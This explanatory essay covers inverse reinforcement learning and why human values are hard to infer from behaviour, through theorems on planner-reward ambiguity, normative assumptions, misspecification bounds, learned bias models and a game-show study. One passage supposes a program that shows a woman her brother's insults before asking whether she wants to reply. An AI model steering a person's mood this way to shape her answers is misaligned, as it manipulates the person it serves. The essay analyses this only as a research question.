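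Evidence about how a person reached a decision might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet by her opponent, Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter him, she estimates it from his confident manner and calls if it is below half. Both versions of Alice make the same call for opposite reasons, and anyone who could read their algorithms would see the difference.

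Reading the algorithm behind a person's choices reveals their values only if the observer knows what its variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. A brain scan showing that the sister was furious wouldn't settle whether she acted out of anger or because she values revenge, since someone who values revenge can be furious too.

### How this differs from the usual ambiguity

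Two other ambiguities in IRL are harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how the options rank, so the best action stays the same. Researchers call this representational unidentifiability.

A second kind of ambiguity, experimental unidentifiability, arises when the observed situations don't distinguish between two rewards. If the sister is rational, she may have revealed the bankruptcy to hurt her brother or because she thought the family should know. A program could find out which by watching her when she can hurt him in some other way. If someone always acts optimally, observing their behaviour across enough different environments removes this ambiguity.

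The ambiguity between planner and reward remains, and it can reverse what a program should do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret in the technical sense, the shortfall from the best available decision. Take any reward *R* and any plan the program might follow. Let *V* be the total reward that a plan earns under *R*. Then

$$\text{regret under } R + \text{regret under } {-R} = V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{worst}}$$

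The right-hand side is the largest regret possible under *R*, so the program's regret must be at least half of that under one of the two rewards, both of which are compatible with the sister's behaviour. If the worst possible mistake would leave her 10 units worse off, then whatever the program does, it leaves her at least 5 units worse off under one of these rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer found little new in this part and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

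### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They compare realistic explanations of someone's behaviour with degenerate ones that merely restate it. In one degenerate explanation, the reward is 1 for whatever the sister does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.

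A short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") turns any compatible pair into her policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. Another short instruction turns the policy into the degenerate pair. If each instruction adds at most *c* to the length, then

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(\text{any compatible pair}) + 2c$$

Any other explanation can therefore be at most slightly simpler than the degenerate explanation. A learner that adopted the degenerate explanation would conclude that the sister never makes a mistake and valued every word of her outburst.

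A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of length. If describing the sister's actual values and temper takes 20 more bits than describing the degenerate pair, the prior makes the degenerate pair about a million times more probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations take more bits. A realistic explanation has to specify how much anger diverts her from her aims in every situation, depending on who mocks her and who is listening. It also has to include answers to questions on which people disagree. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also point out that, after thousands of years of debate about human rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour.

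These arguments show that a realistic explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour it explains. The shortest way to predict the sister's behaviour may be to describe what she wants and what makes her lose her temper. If so, the realistic explanation would be about as simple as the degenerate one.

The argument from reversal does not depend on the conjecture. A woman who always wants to keep the secret, but reveals it when mocked, behaves the same way as one who always wants to reveal it, but keeps it when calm. Two minus signs turn the first description into the second, so simplicity can hardly distinguish between them.

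Other versions of Occam's razor have similar problems. The simplest reward is to care about nothing, and the simplest planners include perfect rationality and perfect anti-rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that also counting computation time doesn't pick out the true explanation. In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the simplicity penalties used in machine learning would also fail.

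### Taking her word for it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines these as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. Since no observation can favour one such pair over another, he regards the assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward. He judges them by whether people find the resulting definition a good one, since they aren't correct or incorrect in themselves.

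His first candidate for a normative assumption is that people mean it when they say they regret something. Suppose the sister tells a friend the next morning, "I wish I'd kept my mouth shut." Without such an assumption, her remark is only another action to explain, and a vengeful woman who likes to appear sorry might say the same.

Suppose the program gives the vengeful and peaceful explanations equal probability, and a programmer adds the assumption that peaceful people express regret after 80 per cent of their outbursts and vengeful people after 20 per cent. Her expression of regret then raises the probability of the peaceful explanation from 0.5 to 0.8. The programmer can't estimate those percentages from behaviour, because that would require people already sorted into peaceful and vengeful.

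The assumption doesn't exclude every strange explanation. Armstrong describes someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance and sounds happy only with the sword. If his stated regret is accurate, he prefers the sword. But he could still be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails. Watching whether he tries to get swords would make this explanation less plausible, but only if we also prefer simple explanations.

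Armstrong accepts that whether stated regret is genuine depends on the context. The sister's remark is weaker evidence of regret if she makes it to her mother, who is demanding an apology. If the program needs a long list of such exceptions, the assumption is no longer simple, and it becomes hard again to tell values from complicated biases. He also warns against building a system that only minimises regret, which might keep the sister away from family dinners.

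### Reading her face

In a sequel, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong considers what people's emotions reveal about their values. He compares three versions of a sale. In the first, a buyer offers more after hearing a high but irrelevant number (anchoring). In the second, the seller compliments or insults the buyer, and Armstrong guesses that buyers would pay more after a compliment. In the third, the buyer knows the exchange will be broadcast to the whole world. Armstrong would call the first response a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between.

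In his view, people treat strong emotion, especially in public, as a sign that something they care about is at stake. This supports the vengeful explanation of the dinner, because her brother humiliated her in front of the family. But people also excuse outbursts by saying that someone was too angry to think. So her raised voice supports either explanation, depending on which view the programmer adopts.

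Her expression afterwards may be more informative. If she winces when her brother leaves the table, that would suggest she values peace, provided the wince expresses remorse and not fear of what he will do next. A later section covers formal methods for drawing such inferences.

### Using her account of herself

Armstrong's other candidate is the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories, people tend to feature a few broad emotions, such as shame or joy, and dismiss small, isolated urges as quirks. A program that relies on the sister's story will attribute her outburst to her planner if she says that she isn't cruel and just lost her temper, but to her reward if she has always described herself as someone who doesn't let anyone walk over her.

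People can lie or be wrong about themselves. Training a program on labelled examples of lies doesn't avoid the problem, because the people who label them have their own biases. Armstrong admits that people's stories are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

*We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* suggests that people learn about their own values much as they learn other facts. If so, the sister's account is her best estimate, and she may revise it. A commenter objects that someone who tries a new food and dislikes it has learned about the food, not about their values.

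### If she stands by her anger

Suppose the next morning the sister says her brother had it coming and she would do it again. She expresses no regret, smiles as she tells the story, and says she has always stood up for herself. All three of Armstrong's assumptions now favour the vengeful explanation, so a program that uses them should stop treating the outburst as a lapse.

But she may still be angry the next morning, or may be defending what she did because she can't undo it. If she says two years later that she regrets it, the program needs a rule for choosing between her statements. Assuming that people mean what they say about their past actions doesn't provide one, because she has now said two different things. The programmer could give later statements more weight because she has had time to think, but by then she may also have forgotten how much the insult hurt.

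She might also say, "I was right to be furious, but I shouldn't have told them he was bankrupt." Neither the vengeful nor the peaceful explanation fits this well. A better explanation is that she values respect, and anger made her demand it in a needlessly cruel way. The program could then help her object to the mockery without humiliating anyone, but only if its list of candidate rewards included hers, as with the responder who refused £2 because she couldn't send a complaint.

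### What people already assume about one another

People infer one another's values every day. Children begin to understand desires, intentions and the causal link between emotions and goals at 14 to 18 months, according to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022). If people infer values using shared assumptions, a program might be able to use the same ones.

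Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's values from behaviour. They argue that people's judgements often agree because they share priors that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Langley and colleagues emphasise how much children learn from their surroundings, and report that children whose parents often talk about mental states learn to reason about them earlier. The two claims are compatible if part of what children learn is how to classify behaviour. For example, a father who says "she didn't mean it, she's just tired" teaches his child a normative assumption along with a fact.

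*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a program might acquire these assumptions. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples as biases or preferences, and this is enough for the program to make sense of everything psychologists and novelists have written on the subject. Horter and colleagues' bias detector, which also used a few labelled examples, is a modest attempt at something similar. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate using a few labels, and the program goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled cases. Armstrong argues that greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as a perfect learner can't classify images correctly if it has too few examples to resolve the ambiguous ones.

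Even if this reply is right, behaviour isn't enough without the shared assumptions. The reply is also most convincing where people agree on what counts as a mistake. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, but the sister's relatives might disagree about whether her outburst was a lapse.

### Ruling out the absurd cases

Another reply is that the theorem depends on absurd possibilities that any sensible designer would exclude. A commenter discussing Armstrong's essay described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject the anti-rational explanation, and that a learner might need only a few more tests of this kind.

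Armstrong agreed that any particular reward is easy to reject. But he argued that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the true one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the true reward by hand. The commenter replied that each test removes large groups of rewards. Neither showed how many tests would be enough.

Suppose the program makes only one reasonable assumption, that the sister acts on her values when calm. She keeps the secret on calm evenings, so she must want to keep it then. This rules out two of the four rewards, including the anti-rational woman's. The vengeful and peaceful rewards both remain, with eight compatible planners each. The assumption therefore eliminates the absurd explanations but doesn't favour either of the two that people would actually argue about.

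One of the NIPS reviewers raised a more practical version of this objection, that the paper contains no human data and that existing methods often perform well enough even though they can't guarantee finding the true reward. The objection is fair for programs that only have to predict or imitate people, since every compatible pair makes the same predictions. It is weaker for a program that has to do better than the person, because the program must know which of her actions were mistakes. The next section covers attempts to gain this knowledge by learning the planner from data, using assumptions weaker than a complete theory of human error.

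### Asking her

The program could also ask the sister what she wants and let her correct it. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same values, any difference must come from biases that affect one more than the other. For example, the sister might tell the program on a calm afternoon not to help her hit back, then demand a cruel reply during the next quarrel.

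The difference would show that something besides fixed values was involved, but not whether anger distorted the demand or politeness distorted the instruction. Martin accepts that his method would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps much less of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to answers, because speaking is part of behaviour. A program learns from what the sister says only if it assumes she is telling it about her values.

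Asking does make mistakes easier to fix. If the program holds back a message that she really wanted to send, she can tell it so and send the message an hour later. The theorem's half-maximal regret applies to a program that must act without any assumption about her rationality, whereas this one assumes that her corrections are usually right and can change what it does when she corrects it.

But the program still needs a rule for corrections she makes while angry. If it always follows her latest correction, it will send the cruel reply. If it lets her calm instructions override her angry ones, it has assumed in advance that the peaceful explanation is right, and she can't correct that assumption during a quarrel.

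The program may also influence her mood when she answers. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward badly. If the program shows the sister her brother's most insulting messages and then asks whether she wants to reply, it overrides her reward if the peaceful explanation is correct, but gives her an opportunity she wanted if the vengeful one is.

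## Learning how a person departs from the assumed model

A program's model of how people choose will always be somewhat wrong, and some kinds of error distort the inferred values more than others. For example, a tired person's careless choices may distort them less than a model that slightly overestimates how much someone cares about next week.

### Which errors the Boltzmann rule tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which departures from the Boltzmann rule are harmless. They assume the program knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every situation, so any remaining error comes from the model.

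An inferred reward can be judged by two standards. The lower one requires it to have the same best plan as the true reward. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets this standard whenever the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation and takes every action at least occasionally. The higher standard requires the inferred reward to rank all possible plans in the same order as the true reward, which matters if the best plan is unavailable. The program meets this standard only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, though β can have any value.

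For the bicycle seller, £50 was worth one unit. If insults add half a unit to his inclination to refuse, he still accepts 62 per cent of rude offers, and the program correctly infers that accepting is better. If insults add two units, as assumed earlier, the program wrongly infers that refusing is better.

The table applies these results to some effects that a feeling might have.

| Effect of the feeling | Best plan guaranteed right? | Order of all plans guaranteed right? |
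|---|---|---|
| Makes choices equally erratic everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Makes choices more erratic in some situations than in others | Yes | No |
| Makes a worse option the most common choice | No | No |
| Changes how much the future counts | No | No |
| Changes how likely the person thinks various results are | No | No |

Skalse and Abate found that, by either standard, a program that assumes people always choose perfectly is not robust to any misspecification.

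### Why a nearly correct model may not be enough

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct estimate of how much the future counts might not lead to a nearly correct reward, although their 2023 paper suggested that it presumably would. They measure the distance *d* between two rewards on a scale from 0, if the rewards rank all plans in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that following one reward does little harm by the standards of the other.

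Their general criterion for the Boltzmann rule is that the error stays within ε if and only if

$$\text{actual behaviour under } R = \text{assumed behaviour under } t(R), \quad\text{with } d(R,t(R)) \le \varepsilon$$

for every reward *R* that the person might have. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the Boltzmann rule says someone with a slightly different reward would behave.

Suppose polite and rude buyers come to the bicycle seller equally often, whatever he does. If insults add half a unit to his inclination to refuse, he behaves like a calm man who values a rude buyer's £50 at half a unit. The distance between the calm man's reward and the seller's is 0.16. If insults add two units, the distance is 0.71. But the criterion covers every reward the seller might have. If £50 were worth only half a unit to him, the milder anger would make him indifferent to a rude buyer's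 offer.

Discounting is harder to get right. A discount factor γ of 0.9 means that a benefit counts for nine-tenths as much if it comes one step later. Say a man with toothache can ignore it, which is worth 0 to him, or go for a check-up this week and have a filling the next. If the check-up is worth *c* and the filling *f*, going is worth *c* + γ*f*. He values the check-up at −4 and the filling, which ends the pain, at 5. With his γ of 0.9, going is worth 0.5, so he goes 62 per cent of the time. The program is given his choices but assumes his γ is 0.8.

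| Reward | Check-up | Filling | Value of going if γ = 0.8 | Value of going if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man's own | −4 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Candidate A | −3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 8.5 | −10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both candidates fit what he does, so the program can't distinguish between them. Candidate A is close to the truth. Under candidate B, he loves check-ups and hates fillings, which, with his real γ, implies that he should stay at home. With the right γ, the program still couldn't have determined how his reward was divided between the two visits, but going would have been worth 0.5 under every candidate.

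A better estimate of γ doesn't remove the misleading candidates. If the program believes that γ is 0.89, a reward of 89.5 for the check-up and −100 for the filling fits his behaviour and still implies that he should stay at home. Skalse and Abate prove that something similar can happen in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. They prove the same for errors about the consequences of actions, which would include a frightened person's exaggerated idea of the danger.

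These worst cases require increasingly strange rewards as the estimate improves. If the program considered only rewards between -10 and 10 units for each visit, a γ of 0.89 would always give it the right answer about this man. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that someone has to make sure the restricted set still includes the true reward. This is a serious difficulty in practice, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

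They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Someone who accepts an offer 51 per cent of the time seems to want it slightly, but at 49 per cent she seems slightly averse to it. Their scale puts the two inferred rewards at the maximum distance from each other. If she barely cares, that exaggerates the harm, since either decision would suit her almost equally well. But she may care a great deal and choose carelessly, and her choices would look the same.

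### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case. They consider tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they show how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

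A small departure from the assumed model can mislead the program if the person is biased towards precisely the actions in the record. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward determines whether low or high numbers are better for her. Low numbers are better, but she overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the record contains a single choice, and it is 1, the program will conclude that she wants high numbers. Her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from what the program assumed, because the interval is so narrow.

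Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen by accident. Anger and craving make people favour particular options, but they would rarely affect a 30-degree turn of the wheel without also affecting turns of 29 and 31 degrees.

Their more hopeful result concerns a reward described by a set of numbers θ. Let π\* be the person's actual behaviour, π̃ the behaviour that the program assumes, and θ̃ the reward that the program infers. Then, on average over possible records,

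$$\lVert \tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\times\; \text{average over situations of } D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)$$

*D<sub>KL</sub>*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are the same. The divergence on the right uses the true reward and gives more weight to situations the person is often in. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error.

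The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, only one reward fits the data best. Second, for both the actual and the assumed behaviour, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least *c* as θ changes. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding can't make people less likely to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. A footballer whose nerves make him take worse penalties in more important matches could violate the condition, and so could a calm person planning a route. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small maze where going up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not in between.

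To see how useful the guarantee is, suppose the bicycle seller's unknown reward for accepting a rude buyer's £50 lies between −2 and 2, and its true value is 1.

| Effect of insults | Value the program infers | Actual error | Largest error the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 units to refusing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Add 2 units to refusing | −1 | 2 | 7.2 |

The guarantee is nearly exact for mild irritation but useless for real anger, because the error could never exceed 4 anyway. Theorems about small errors in a model are therefore of little use for strong feelings, which cause large errors.

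Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations. On a small grid, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or a nearer one worth 1, with a 30 per cent chance that any move would go astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, while others were short-sighted. In both cases, the program's error about the distant goal's value grew steadily with the difference between the person's behaviour and the program's model of it. A simulated spacecraft landing gave similar results.

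Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a landing game. Many players failed to allow properly for gravity and crashed. The researchers trained a model to imitate all ten and gradually mixed it into the assumption of near-perfect play used by a program that inferred the landing pad's position. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed play became more like that of the ten people, and no small error in the model of the player caused a large error in the inferred reward.

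This is encouraging evidence about clumsiness. But the only unknown was the position of a landing pad, which the players probably didn't feel strongly about. The program also got closer to the truth by mixing in a copy of the players' behaviour. Someone trying to improve a model of anger has no comparable copy of people's behaviour in which the effect of anger is already separated from what they want.

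Skalse and Abate object to both of the guarantee's conditions. More than one reward usually fits people's behaviour equally well, as with the man's check-up and filling, and Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the second condition holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, because doubling every reward makes that distance large without changing any decision. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the guarantee when its conditions failed could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

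### Learning the planner from data

A programmer could try to have the program learn a model of people's biases instead of writing down a better one by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They represented the planner with a neural network that takes a task's map and a reward and returns a probability for each action. If the network can represent many kinds of planner, the programmer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the person is impatient, overconfident or something else.

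Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the program can't learn both the planner and the rewards without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. Each of their two algorithms adds one more assumption.

The first needs some tasks in which the rewards are known. It has two steps:

1. Adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour in those tasks, given the known rewards.
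2. Hold the network fixed and, in each of the other tasks, search for the reward that makes it reproduce what the person did.

The second algorithm doesn't need known rewards, but it assumes that the person is close to rational:

1. Train the network to imitate a simulated rational planner on invented tasks.
2. Starting from that network, adjust both the planner and the rewards until together they reproduce the person's behaviour.

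Because the second algorithm starts from a rational planner and adjusts it gradually, it is unlikely to reach anti-rational planners or other absurd solutions that fit the data equally well.

A simplified example with one unknown bias shows how the algorithms differ. A woman dreads pain, and her log-odds of doing something painful are

$$\text{benefit} - d \times \text{pain}$$

where *d* is 1 for a rational person. In a laboratory, experimenters offer her a payment worth 6 units for keeping her hand in cold water, and they put the pain at 4 units. She agrees 12 per cent of the time, so her log-odds are −2 and *d* is 2. She also goes to the dentist 27 per cent of the time when a visit is due, giving log-odds of −1. If a visit hurts as much as the cold water, the first algorithm infers that she values the benefit at 7. A program that assumed she was rational would have said 3.

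The second algorithm starts with *d* at 1. If its only data are her visits to one dentist, a benefit of 3 fits them perfectly, so *d* stays at 1. To learn *d*, it needs data from several situations with the same reward. Suppose another dentist offers the same treatment with only one unit of pain, and she goes to him with log-odds of 5. Three fewer units of pain raise her log-odds by 6, so *d* must be 2 if the algorithm's formula is right. A flexible network without this formula could explain her choices about the two dentists in other ways.

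Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people moving around grids, with biases that included short-sightedness and overconfidence. A learned planner could lead to better rewards than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and using one in place of an exact calculation reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need a compromise between learning from data and building in what is already known about human biases.

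Less accuracy may be lost to approximation as networks improve. The need for known rewards or near-rational people will remain, because it comes from the inference problem itself. This need is hardest to meet where feelings are strong. Experimenters know what they pay people in money games, but a planner learned from calm players won't include the dread people feel about a dentist's drill. If a person's feelings make her behave very differently from a rational planner, the second algorithm starts from an inaccurate model of how she plans.

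### When a known bias helps

A bias can make someone's choices more informative if the program models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show this in *Human Irrationality* using simulated people, whose biases they created by changing the equation a rational planner uses to value its actions.

Suppose a visit to the dentist causes 4 units of pain, and a program must infer whether a patient values healthy teeth at 5 or at 9. A rational patient goes in either case, so the program can't infer the value from her choice. A patient who dreads the pain and counts it double goes only if she values healthy teeth at more than 8. The program can therefore infer the value from her choice, since it is 9 if she goes and 5 if she stays home.

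If she stays at home and the program wrongly models her as rational, it will infer that healthy teeth are worth less than 4 to her, or attribute her absence to chance. Chan and colleagues found that a program that treats a systematically biased person as rational with random errors can do worse than one that ignores her behaviour and keeps its prior.

The advantage therefore depends on having the right model, which in the example was one where the patient counted pain double. If she had counted it at 2.5 times its real value, she would have stayed at home even if she valued healthy teeth at 9, and the program would still have inferred with certainty that she valued them at 5.

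### A planning depth that changes with the situation

A model can also learn one part of the planner from data and fix the rest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) estimate how far ahead a person plans in each situation. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards indefinitely, but someone stepping out of the way of a car may be thinking only about the next second.

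The data were recordings from two computer games. In one, 52 people tried to cross a road with traffic within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car before running out of fuel or crashing.

The standard method in the comparison, adversarial IRL, trains two networks against each other. One learns to tell the participants' actions from those of a simulated player, and its judgements supply the reward. The other, the simulated player, learns to earn that reward. Kim and colleagues replaced the simulated player with several, all pursuing the same reward but adding it up over different numbers of steps. In the crossing game the numbers were 2, 3, 5 and 10, and in the driving game they covered between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. Each player used a learned estimate for whatever came later. Another network, the router, then combined them:

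$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s)$$

Here π<sub>h</sub> is the player that looks *h* steps ahead, and *p*(*h* | *s*) is the weight the router gives it in situation *s*. Kim and colleagues chose these weights to fit what the participants did.

They tested the method on crossings and traffic scenarios held out of training. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's.

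| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth, the same in every situation | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depths mixed in fixed proportions within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depths mixed according to the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing game, a single limited depth produced most of the improvement. Mixing several depths in fixed proportions added less than a point, and letting the mixture vary with the situation added three points. On the highway, the varying mixture accounted for about half of the improvement. Direct imitation did better still, as expected of a method trained only to predict actions. It can't replace IRL because it doesn't infer what people want, but its better results show that even the best reward-based method missed regularities in people's behavior.

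The inferred reward changed much less than the predictions did. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the new method and the standard one gave each possible action. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of the new method correlated with one another at about 0.80 and 0.87, so switching methods changed the rewards only slightly more than rerunning the new method did.

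One interpretation is that the inferred reward is robust and the standard method goes wrong mainly in how it turns that reward into actions. In the crossing game, the rewards inferred by both methods favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, yet participants stood still more often in six of them. The two findings are compatible, since someone who wants to get across will still wait for a gap in the traffic.

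The design also favoured agreement. The reward was learned with every depth weighted equally in every situation, and the router was fitted afterwards, so the router's estimate of a participant's foresight couldn't change her inferred reward. Nor does agreement show that either method is right, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. If fear makes people stand still, both methods might infer a weaker desire to cross.

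### Depth of planning, anxiety and impulsivity

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with participants' answers to psychological questionnaires. In the crossing game, people with higher anxiety scores varied their depth less, with a correlation of −0.30 (*p* = 0.033). After controlling for how well people had played, they found that the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.108). They also found that the correlation could arise from differences in people's overall mix of depths, even if people did not differ in how they adapted to the situation.

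The other measure was how much people's depth changed when a vehicle was near. On the highway, depth changed more in people who scored higher for motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. The correlation was 0.29 (*p* = 0.048), or 0.42 (*p* = 0.003) when controlling for performance. The corresponding results in the crossing game weren't significant. The highway measure also ranked drivers quite differently when Kim and colleagues retrained the model from different random starting points. Its reproducibility was only 0.17 to 0.28, so averaging over three runs may not have removed much of the noise.

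Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show what a feeling does at the moment of choice. A questionnaire gives one score per person, but fear may rise when a lorry approaches and fall a second later, and a person who scores as anxious can be calm during a game. To connect the depth to momentary feelings, researchers would need to measure or change people's feelings while they play. Kim and colleagues suggest changing foresight itself, for example through time pressure.

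The effect of danger also differed between the games. Near a vehicle, the router gave more weight to short-sighted planning in the crossing game but to far-sighted planning on the highway. A built-in rule that danger shortens people's foresight would therefore have been correct only for the crossing game.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The woman who dreads the dentist may discover that treatment hurts less than she feared. Her later choices would then be a better guide to her values than her early ones. Most IRL methods assume that people's behaviour doesn't change in this way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what a program can infer from someone who is still learning, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best.

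The paper's first kind of learner has "no regret", where regret again means lost reward and not the emotion. Her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. A program can do almost as well as she does by predicting that whatever she chose last is best. If she has lost a total of *f*(*T*) after *T* choices, the program's recommendations lose at most 1 + *f*(*T*). For example, if the viewer has missed out on 10 units of enjoyment over 1,000 evenings, a program that copied her would miss out on no more than 11.

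But the program can't reliably learn how much the viewer likes anything. The paper proves that for any inference method, there is some no-regret learner whose reward the method keeps getting wrong, with errors that don't shrink. Once the viewer watches only thrillers, her choices no longer reveal whether she likes comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule, using her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually become correct. She keeps making mistakes, but she makes those that lose little reward more often than those that lose a lot. A program given β can therefore recover the strength of her preferences, apart from an arbitrary zero point, from how often she picks each option. As with Chan and colleagues' biased patients, her errors are informative because the program has an accurate model of how she makes them.

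Both guarantees require mistakes of a particular kind to disappear over time. The woman's fear of the dentist may disappear if she goes often enough to find out that she was wrong. If it keeps her at home, she never finds out, and her losses grow with every visit she misses. The bicycle seller's anger doesn't fade with practice either, so if he wants only the money, his losses also keep growing and he isn't a no-regret learner. If each new insult distorts his judgement as much as the last, he isn't the second kind of learner either.

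### What takes the place of a fixed model of affect

None of these methods requires a programmer to specify how anger or dread affects choice. They differ in what they learn and what information they need.

| Method | What the program learns | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, with some known rewards | The whole planner | The known rewards are correct, and the person plans in the same way in the other tasks |
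| Shah and colleagues, without known rewards | The planner and the rewards | The person is nearly rational, and plans in the same way in every task |
| Kim and colleagues | How far ahead the person plans in each situation | The reward is the same at every depth, and depth is what varies |
| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* | The best option, or the whole reward | The person's losses or false estimates die out over time |

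In the first method, the known rewards can include a judgement about feelings. The experimenters set the pain of the cold water at 4 units. The woman agreed to it so rarely that the program inferred she counted pain double, and it treated this as a bias. With that bias removed, the program calculates that a dentist visit brings her a benefit of 7 and a pain of 4, so it should book the appointment she keeps avoiding.

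Suppose the experimenters count dread as a real harm and rate the whole experience as 8 units bad for her. The same choices then give a *d* of 1, which makes her perfectly rational under this model. If the dentist is also 8 units bad for her and the benefit is still 7, the program should leave her at home. The two versions predict the same behavior but give opposite advice, because the experimenters decided before any learning began whether to count her dread as part of the harm from the cold water.

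## Using emotional reactions as evidence: a television game show

A person's reaction to the result of her choice may reveal a motive that the choice left unclear. Psychologists have studied such reactions using recordings of *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ran from 2007 to 2009.

In the final round, two contestants play for a jackpot. Each secretly chooses to "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the money equally. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of the audience and can make non-binding promises. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler report that 53 per cent of the 574 finalists in 287 episodes split. The jackpots averaged about £13,400.

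### One choice, several motives

A contestant who cares only about her winnings should steal, because stealing never pays less than splitting and sometimes pays more. Another may split because she values fairness or doesn't want to look like a "jerk" on television. If she is sure the other player will steal, splitting costs her nothing and makes her look nice. A contestant may also steal without being greedy, because she doesn't want to look like a "sucker" or go home with nothing while the other player takes all the money.

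Suppose a teacher plays a postman for £10,000 and thinks he is equally likely to split or steal. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula from the ultimatum game, she loses α for each pound she is behind him and γ for each pound she is ahead. Stealing is then better for her than splitting by

$$2{,}500 + 5{,}000\,(\alpha-\gamma)$$

If she dislikes being ahead as much as being behind, α equals γ and the second term is zero. Stealing is then better by £2,500 however strongly she dislikes inequality, just as it is for someone who wants only the money. A program therefore can't infer from her stealing whether she dislikes inequality or wants only the money, and observing her steal again with the same expectations wouldn't help.

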